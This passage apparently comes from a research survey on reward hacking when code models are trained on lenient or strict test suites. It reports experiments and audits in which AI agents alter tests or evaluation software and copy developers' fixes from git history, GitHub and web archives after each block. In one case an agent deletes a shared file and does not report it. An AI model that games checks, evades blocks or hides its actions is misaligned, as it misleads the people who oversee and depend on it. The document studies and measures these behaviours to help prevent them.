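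Seeing the reference fix also helps the attacker by showing it what to avoid. When the model could not see the fix, 31 percent of its passing patches were correct, compared with 4 percent when it could. Sonnet 5.5 may have remembered some fixes from its training data, or the shortest patch may have been the correct one. A policy in training does not see the reference fix, so the attacker's 32.0 percent rate without the fix is more relevant than its rate with it. Unlike this attacker, though, a policy gets many attempts at the same task and is updated after each batch.

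The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 11 tasks out of 49 is wide, from about 13 to 36 percent. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, and the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

### Different but valid

All three rates count patches that behave differently from the reference fix on at least one input. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. In one Django task, the issue asks for an empty result when the user supplies an empty list of fields. The reference fix does this for every kind of empty collection, while the attacker's patch does it only for lists, which still satisfies the issue.

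Stricter counts give lower rates. A person read the first attacker's 20 passing patches that were not exact copies. Counting only the patches the reader judged to be real exploits leaves 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3 percent), and counting only patches that differ on an input the issue describes leaves 4 (8.2 percent). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

Wang and colleagues had met the same difficulty with patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. They had a language model write tests to distinguish each passing patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6 percent of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix. They read 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches among the 77 is therefore between 29 and 95 percent. The researchers point to vague issue statements in the benchmark,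 which leave no firm standard for judging a patch.

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. One of them was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that should reject points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was turned off. The patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts both ordinary and imaginary points. The developers kept the check and corrected how it recognizes imaginary numbers. Both versions pass the official tests because no test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off.

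Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 programs for small exercises that had earned a reward from MBPP's three tests but failed a larger, automatically generated suite. The paper found that only 47.57 percent of them were actually wrong.

Yao and colleagues propose a rule to avoid counting harmless differences as errors. A test proves a passing patch wrong only if it checks a requirement in the specification, the reference solution passes it, and the patch fails it. The first condition excludes tests of arbitrary choices in the reference solution. The second guards against tests whose expected answer is wrong. People or models must still decide what the specification requires, which is hard when a requirement is only implied. In one DeepSWE task, the program takes a setting that ends with a colon and a file name. The instructions do not make clear whether the file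 name may itself contain a colon. The reference solution allows it, but many of the models' patches do not.

### Wrong patches that earned a reward

Attack rates measure how often a model can get wrong programs past the tests when it tries. Rajan examined public datasets of agent sessions that ended in a passing patch to find out what wrong programs tests had already accepted. Developers train new models to imitate such sessions. They choose the sessions by whether the patch passes the tests, so if the tests are lenient, the new model learns wrong fixes this way too.

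The method resembles the second stage of the comparison above. A model writes inputs for each patch and marks those that the issue describes. The software runs the patch and the reference fix on the inputs. If the results differ on a marked input, models review the difference and decide whether the patch is wrong.

SWE-smith's developers used a dataset of 5,016 sessions to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. In the audit's first pass, which covered some of these sessions, 19.4 percent of the patches differed from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes, and the reviewing models judged 6.9 percent to be wrong. The figure for R2E-Gym, another source of training tasks, was 5.4 percent. A second pass over the rest of SWE-smith's sessions brought the number of fixes judged wrong to 324, or about 6.5 percent of the dataset.

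*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) presents a newer collection from NVIDIA, also made for training one model on another's output. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded Python patches from 229 repositories, each for a different task, and could compare 384 with the reference. The reviewing models judged nine of them wrong, or 2.3 percent (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.4). Two were the patches that passed tests of unrelated work. The other seven were incomplete fixes or damaged existing behaviour. One was for a function that should draw a random sample from a stream of items. On the issue's own example, the patched function still returned the first items in their original order.

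These percentages are much lower than the attack rates, but the two measure different things. An attack rate is the share of tasks on which at least one wrong patch can pass. The training-data percentages are shares of passing patches, written by agents that were mostly trying to solve the task.

Neither is the error rate b from the previous section, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. To get from one to the other, let f be the share of passing programs that are wrong, and q the share of all programs that pass. Assume that the tests reject no correct program. Wrong programs that pass then make up fq of all programs, and correct ones make up (1 − f)q. All the remaining programs are wrong, so

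b = fq / (1 − (1 − f)q)

Suppose f, the share of passing programs that are wrong, is 6.9 percent. Then b, the share of wrong programs that pass, is 0.8 percent if 10 percent of all programs pass, 6.5 percent if half pass, and 38 percent if 90 percent pass. The share of wrong programs among the passes can therefore be small even when the tests are very lenient, if the model rarely writes a wrong program.

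### Newer benchmarks

SWE-bench Pro V2 came out in October 2026, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the original's tasks. They discarded 33 tasks because of insufficient tests and repaired one by adding a check, but wrote no new tests for the others. One of the two automated audits that guided their work examined only failed attempts, so it could reveal tests that were too strict but not wrong patches that passed.

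Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, as well as tasks from three other benchmarks released in 2026. The model usually had two attempts at each task, one with only the information an agent would normally see and one with the tests as well. The audit counted a passing patch only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed wrong patch |
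|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

One wrong patch for SWE-bench Pro V2 was supposed to rewrite database queries. It is only a table of the 16 queries in the tests and their expected results, so it cannot rewrite any other query. Another was supposed to add a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, but it blocks only the two that the tests try. On a further 35 of the 100 tasks, a patch passed the tests but the extra checks did not settle whether it was correct. Rajan left these out of the count.

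Attacks can also miss gaps in a grader. Terminal-Bench-Science grades results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, so Rajan also tested its graders by deliberately corrupting correct results. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results, and the single-attempt attacks had exposed none of those five. One of them checked only a table's number of rows and its smallest value, and it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced every location in the table with NaN ("not a number").

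Models judged which patches were wrong in the training data and the newer benchmarks, and no person labelled any of these cases. Running a test reliably shows that a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, but deciding whether the specification rules out that behaviour requires interpretation. Rajan used Claude models to write the attacks, write the tests and interpret the specifications, so a misreading that these models share could go unnoticed. A model also judged whether a new test would catch a given wrong patch. Rajan checked its positive verdicts by running the code, which could settle 61 of them, and 31 of those were right.

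## Errors that training repeats and errors it learns to seek

A model that trains on a lenient test suite earns rewards for some wrong programs. It may keep writing the same kinds of wrong program as before, while training favours the ones that happen to pass (selection). Or it may adopt a new way of working because that approach passes the tests without solving the task (learned exploitation). Learned exploitation requires an exploitable false positive, meaning one that the model can keep reproducing.

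The share of rewarded programs that are wrong helps distinguish selection from learned exploitation. It stays near its starting level under selection, but learned exploitation raises it, sometimes until nearly every rewarded program is wrong.

### What the advantage can tell apart

Because GRPO compares only rewards, an update favours a correct program and a false positive in the same group equally. It can favour them only over programs that fail, so its effect depends on the other programs in the group.

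| Programs in the group | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Correct programs and failures | Makes correct programs more likely |
| Correct programs, false positives and failures | Makes correct programs and false positives more likely |
| False positives and failures | Makes only wrong programs more likely |
| Correct programs and false positives | None, because every program passes |

Suppose that on one task 30 percent of the model's programs are correct, 10 percent are false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests), and 60 percent fail. If training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor until none fail, 75 percent will be correct and 25 percent will be false positives. False positives are still a quarter of the passing programs, as they were before training. The pass rate has risen by 60 points and the true success rate by 45.

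The reward can still favour one way of working over another. Suppose the model uses a trick in some of its programs and makes an honest attempt in the rest. The trick never solves the task but passes the tests with probability t. An honest attempt is correct, and passes, with probability s, and otherwise fails. As with correct and wrong programs under random errors, the gap between the two average advantages is the difference in pass rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards:

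(t − s) / σ

Training therefore moves the model towards the trick whenever the trick passes more often than honest work does. Suppose the trick always passes and appears in 10 percent of programs, while honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time. Then 46 percent of programs pass, and each program that uses the trick gets an advantage of +1.08. An honest attempt that succeeds also gets +1.08, but one that fails gets −0.92, so honest attempts average −0.12. The gap is wider on harder tasks, because honest attempts fail more often.

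This mechanism needs a trick that the model can repeat. Many false positives are real attempts to solve the task that contain a bug no test covers. The model has no general method for producing such a bug while avoiding the ones the tests would catch, so training has little to reinforce unless the same task comes up many times.

### A controlled comparison on MBPP

In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment that measured how an ordinary lenient test suite affects training. Zhang used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The reward for one copy came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, while the other copy's reward came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task, which replaced the originals. Each run lasted 400 steps, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty. Zhang repeated the pair of runs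 with five random seeds, and both runs in each pair had the same seed, settings and computing budget.

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. In one of them, the average harm would count as small if the original tests lowered the model's score on new tasks by less than 1.5 points.

The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang scored both copies on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, using the larger generated test sets. The copy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound was 0.75 points, half the margin. The extra reward therefore brought no matching gain in ability, and training on the more lenient original tests did little measurable harm.

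That bound looks less reassuring because the gains from training were also small. Both copies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average improvement. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect true gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Only about 7 percent of the rewarded programs were truly wrong, which is also a modest share. About 15 percent failed the extra tests, but only 47.57 percent of those were truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the task does not permit, differences of convention, or time limits.

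Zhang reached this figure by applying written rules to all 2,821 false positives. The first version of the rules gave 68.84 percent and a later one 59.91 percent, as Zhang excused more programs with each revision. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the false positives cluster on a few tasks. The audit also shows that the extra tests reject some correct programs, so the experiment compared two imperfect rewards.

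### Predicting which tasks will reward wrong programs

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran them on both sets of tests. Zhang measured how lenient a task's original tests were by the share of programs passing them that failed the extra tests. Across 216 tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered the correlation only to 0.79.

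The errors were concentrated in the 77 of 250 training tasks that the audit marked as lenient. False positives made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on those tasks, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
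| Correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on tasks marked lenient | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was a false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

Llama's higher share of truly wrong programs is the least certain figure, because Zhang checked its programs less thoroughly and some were not valid Python.

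The last row shows how often the update could favour only false positives. This happened much more often on tasks where every passing sample in the audit had been a false positive. On those tasks, only 14.9 percent of the groups with both passes and failures contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8 percent on tasks where the audit had found no false positives. The reward therefore pushed the models towards wrong programs on some tasks, and the remaining question is whether the models began to produce more of them.

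### Signs of selection

If the models had learned to exploit the tests, false positives should have become more common. In the Qwen model, false positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In the DeepSeek model, the share fell slightly.

The models also produced these wrong answers before training. Zhang picked 11 cases in which a task kept rewarding the same wrong output, and sampled new programs for those tasks from the three untrained models. In 9 of the 11 cases, the typical wrong output among samples that passed only the original tests was at least as common before training as after it.

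The models did not converge on a single wrong program either. In the largest of these cases, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and a search of the false positives found no sign of deliberate cheating. Zhang also checked whether training had made two of the models more confident in their false positives than in correct programs of similar length. Any such difference was too small for the test to detect.

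One result hints at damage that does not show in the average. On the 47 new MBPP tasks with lenient original tests, the Qwen model trained on the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five tasks account for 60 percent of that difference, and the DeepSeek model trained on the extra tests finished 1.39 points behind on such tasks.

Four hundred steps may be too few for a model to learn an exploit. Zhang therefore trained the DeepSeek and Llama models in new runs of 800 steps, with three seeds for each reward. The share of groups in which every pass was a false positive did not reliably rise in any of the 12 runs. This is fairly strong evidence against a rise for DeepSeek, since the test had good odds of detecting one of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the test had about a 63 percent chance of missing a rise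 of four points over the whole run.

Even 800 steps gave the models little practice on each task. The reported totals imply that each step used 16 programs from two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with random flips, each problem came up about 33 times. A bug that passes on only one task has few chances to spread when that task comes up three times in a run. The experiment also used short exercises and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it cannot show what a larger model would do with longer tasks.

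### One word that earns the reward

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, for which they deliberately added errors to a verifier. They used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 rather than code, which let them compute every true answer and track how often the faulty verifier was wrong. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

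The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved on the first attempt after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6 percent and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2 percent.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
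| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the rejected format mostly delayed learning. The model could avoid the format and then learn as usual. All three systematic false positives left the models performing well below those trained with a correct verifier, and the "python" one left them worse than before training.

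The two words had different effects because only "python" came with a different way of answering. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. Once all its answers contain the word, they all earn the same reward and the model stops improving, but it keeps much of what it has learned. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result that they gave as the answer. Training reinforced this habit at the expense of doing the arithmetic.

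Egashira and colleagues measured the link between a trigger and correct answers with what they call the conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t

Here A\* is the advantage that an answer would receive from a correct verifier. C is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, using a different three-word trigger phrase each time. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

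| Trigger | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good answers caused the model's performance to plateau at a moderate level. Among phrases associated with bad answers, common ones tended to make performance collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear without doing harm. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem.

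A rare phrase can disappear even though it always earns the reward, perhaps because most groups of answers do not contain it. Each group had four answers, so if 5.9 percent of answers contain the phrase, 78 percent of groups lack it. If 12.8 percent of answers contain it, 58 percent of groups lack it. In the groups that lack it, training favours correct answers without the phrase.

The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" earned the reward for wrong answers only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The formula for the gap, (t − s) / σ, may explain this. At the start, honest attempts succeeded about 20 percent of the time, so a trick that worked half the time still had the higher pass rate. The models presumably learned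 arithmetic faster than the trick could spread, and the gap changed sign once honest attempts succeeded more than half the time. Most test suites repeat their errors every time, so a trick that exploits one keeps passing and honest attempts cannot overtake it in this way.

A trigger is harmless if the model never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were correct. A verifier that ruins one model's training can be safe for another model.

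A verifier's initial error rate also does not predict how much it harms training. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than a verifier that allowed both, but it led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to miss in the accepted direction.

Using a correct verifier on one step in ten repaired most of the damage from near misses and "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

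These errors were artificial, and a word that guarantees full reward is an extreme case. The results may have differed from those on MBPP because the word worked on every problem, so every group that contained it reinforced the same habit. The false positives on MBPP had no such common feature, and a bug that passed on one task did not help on the next. Code training becomes more like the arithmetic experiment when one trick works on many tasks.

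### Cheating learned from examples

A model can use a trick of this kind when it can change the tests themselves. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The model receives a puzzle and the program that checks the answer. To solve the puzzle, it must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can instead alter the puzzle or the check so that a useless answer passes.

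Training rewarded the model for passing the check, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately tested whether the expression solved the original puzzle, and they counted it as reward hacking when the model passed the check without solving the puzzle.

Of eight models trained this way, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained those six to imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the check, including some that passed by cheating. There were about 190 of these among the 15,599 examples, or 1.2 percent.

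After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, the cheating rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it was above 96 percent in the final evaluation. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two smaller models cheated less than 20 percent of the time.

A few examples can have such an effect because training can reinforce only behavior that appears in the model's samples. If a model cheats in one of every 10,000 programs, a group of eight has a 0.08 percent chance of including a program that cheats. If it cheats in one of every 100, the chance rises to 7.7 percent. When the cheating program is the only one in its group that passes, it receives an advantage of +2.65.

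The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, the researchers prepared three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B, which had cheated only modestly after the original preparation, reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent at all three proportions. At 5 percent, the set contained 100 bad examples, fewer than the original 190. Higher proportions also made cheating start earlier.

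The examples affected how the models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, cheated almost entirely by disabling the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the puzzle's target.

The habit carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three of the tests visible, and used another language model to identify solutions written only to pass those tests. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheating rose from 4 percent originally to 41 percent after all the training for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are approximate because the judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

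Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. This required a reliable check of the examples, but only once. Telling the model not to alter the tests also reduced cheating, but it lowered the share of real solutions too, to zero with the strictest wording.

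*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a different remedy, a reward that combines the check's result with a learned score for how closely an answer resembles human or model demonstrations. On Countdown-Code, training on the check alone quickly led to cheating. The combined reward kept cheating minimal and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true result, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations showed cheating. The method works only if most of the demonstrations are honest.

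Models differ in how easily they learn to cheat, and nobody can yet predict these differences. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to new coding problems much more readily. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, Qwen models cheated the most. One difference is that Countdown-Code offered the same few tricks on every puzzle.

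### Shortcuts in repository tasks

Agents that work on repositories have many more ways to earn a reward without solving the task. Some can find the developers' fix in the project's files or on the internet and copy it to pass every test. The copied patch may be functionally correct, in which case a better test suite would not reveal the copying. The reward is still misleading because it reinforces finding the answer rather than working it out.

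In *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, the Qwen Team distinguishes between false positives that arise passively from weak tests and those that an agent actively seeks. The team reviewed training runs of its Qwen-Turbo model and recorded which suspicious behaviours appeared and how often the resulting patches passed. Overall, 59.99 percent of the patches passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Patches that passed |
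|---|---|---|
| Finding the finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Altering the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altering the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |

The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access where tasks did not need it. This may explain why searching the history no longer helped. Finding the finished solution still helped, so training would tend to reinforce it.

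A below-average pass rate in the table does not necessarily mean that training discourages the behaviour, because GRPO compares runs on the same task, while the table's percentages combine all tasks. If agents alter tests mostly on hard tasks, where few honest attempts succeed, the runs that alter tests could have a low pass rate overall and still pass more often than the other runs in their groups.

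The Qwen Team then added a monitor to training. It checks the commands, network connections and edited files in each run against a list of known shortcuts and applies a penalty when it finds one. After each period of training, a reviewing agent checks a sample of runs for new shortcuts, which the developers add to the list. The next table shows the average results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. The last row is the sum of the other two.

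| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored 7.7 points higher on the usual measure but solved far fewer tasks without shortcuts. Late in training, that number dropped sharply, while the model's pass rate could stay high. Shortcuts had begun to replace genuine solutions, as the formula for the gap predicts when a shortcut passes the tests more often than a genuine solution does.

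The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it appears. The same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as honest work. The first row also leaves out every task on which the unmonitored model took a shortcut, including any it could have solved without one. Even so, a fall from 28.57 to 0.56 percent is strong evidence that training affects how often agents take known shortcuts. It also helps fill the gap that Gupta and Joshi noted in research on training agents.

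Poolside, a company that develops coding models, had a similar experience by accident. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run of its Laguna M.1 model whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly.

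They found that the test environments still contained each project's later history, including the developers' fix, and the agent had learned to look for it. After they removed the history, the agent searched for the project on GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, it tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and collections of published software packages, though not all of these attempts succeeded.

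Blocking all internet access would stop agents from copying existing solutions, but many tasks need access, and programmers legitimately look things up. In one case the agent found a published program for a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly, and Adams and colleagues were unsure whether that was cheating. Instructing the agent not to copy existing solutions reduced copying but did not end it. Adams and colleagues now use language models and human reviewers to read runs, since a pass rate does not show how an agent arrived at its answer.

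How much such shortcuts add to a score depends heavily on the model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran SWE-bench Pro again after closing off the main sources of known fixes. Scores fell by less than 1 point for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 Max, and 20.7 points for Composer 2.5. Part of the drop could come from losing legitimate uses of those sources, but Opus 4.6 scored almost as well under the same restrictions.

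### Cheating rates in December 2026

Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent in Gray Swan's own report, so rates can differ widely even between models from the same developer.

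The test covers more than programming. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that its scenarios span 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, which had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

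TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn this habit in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they have done the task. The experiments with Countdown-Code and Qwen-Turbo show that this can happen. The cheating rates alone cannot show how much of each model's behaviour came from a faulty reward and how much from imitating examples.

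## Tests that reject correct programs, and the cost of repairing tests

A test suite is strict if it requires something that the specification does not. A suite that requires an error when `largest` receives an empty list is strict, because the specification does not cover empty lists. A correct program that returns nothing for an empty list fails this test every time, which is a systematic false negative. The same suite can be lenient about other inputs.

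### What strict tests require

Many strict tests check behaviour that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, whose developers fixed three separate issues in one function in a single pull request. The task describes only one issue, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the one described and still fail.

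Other tests depend on names that the developers happened to choose. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the program must show type information in diagrams. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description never mentions it, so a solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test can run.

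A program can fail because of a single space. One SWE-bench Pro task asks for a table of contents written out as text. The instructions show one space before the first vertical bar of each entry, but the hidden tests require two, so a program that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI published this case, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue.

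Tests for contest problems have similar faults. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for one number divided by another, with an error of up to 0.001 allowed. A correct program that printed the answer to ten decimal places failed the tests in TACO, a large collection of coding problems, because those tests compare the output with the expected text character by character.

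Time limits are harder to classify. In a programming contest, the limit is part of the specification, so a program that exceeds it is wrong. A time limit is strict if it rejects programs for reasons unrelated to the specification. In SWE-bench Pro, the grading software for Go projects ran every test in the repository instead of only the relevant ones, so some runs exceeded the time limit or ran out of memory regardless of the patch's quality. Dan and colleagues also found 16 tasks on which any failure in a test file counted against the patch, even if the failing test was unrelated or unreliable.

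### OpenAI's two audits

For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

- On 35.5 percent, the tests required particular implementation details.
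- On 18.8 percent, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4 percent of all 500, but it left 362 tasks unchecked. Three engineers had reviewed each task in 2024 to remove faults of this kind, yet many remained.

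In the July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1 percent. Their judgments matched the agents' in 74 percent of cases for the kinds of fault that the agents identified. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

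These totals include lenient tests and misleading instructions, so they overstate how many tasks reject correct programs. They also leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The reviews left only 65.9 to 72.6 percent of the tasks unchallenged, so the best model must have passed some that the reviews judged broken. Lenient tests, copied fixes and memory can all produce such passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the task description does not explicitly state this requirement. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from Django's release notes. A strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the original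 fix over one that solves the problem independently.

### Unrewarded work and false difficulty

If a strict test rejects every program in a group, the model learns nothing from that group, however many of the programs are correct. If a few programs happen to meet the test's extra requirement, training makes them more likely and the other correct programs less likely.

Suppose eight of the sixteen programs in a group are correct, but only one of them uses the function name that the tests import. With an accurate reward, each correct program would have an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With the strict test, the program that uses that name gets +3.87. The other seven correct programs get −0.26, the same as the wrong ones, so the update makes them less likely.

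The OpenLibrary task has a worse effect because programs that follow the instructions always fail, while a program that writes two spaces can pass. The Youden index is then negative, so training favours programs that disregard the instructions.

Overly strict tests also make tasks look harder than they are. Trainers often look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and an easy task fits that description if its tests accept few of the correct programs. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a model attempt each task in a training collection several times and found that low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved.

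Repairs to SWE-bench Pro confirm that a task can be easy even when every agent has failed it. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, requires listing the applications installed on a Mac. If the program cannot read an application's name, the instructions tell it to use the name of the application's folder, such as Sample.app. The hidden test expects "Sample", because the developers' fix removes the ending. No agent had solved this task, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the instructions mentioned the ending. They looked at 27 such changes to instructions, 18 of them on tasks that every earlier agent had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

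### Filtering tasks before training

The Qwen Team built a filter to remove faulty tasks before training. An agent explores the project, reads the tests and runs commands, then judges whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. Some faults are obvious on inspection, such as instructions that refer to a private Slack conversation, or tests that expect a misspelled word in the output.

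The team compared the agent's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of agent-approved tasks that people had also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the agent also approved. In each version below, the agent judged each task three times and the majority verdict counted.

| Information given to the agent | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
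|---|---|---|
| Task and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With worked examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

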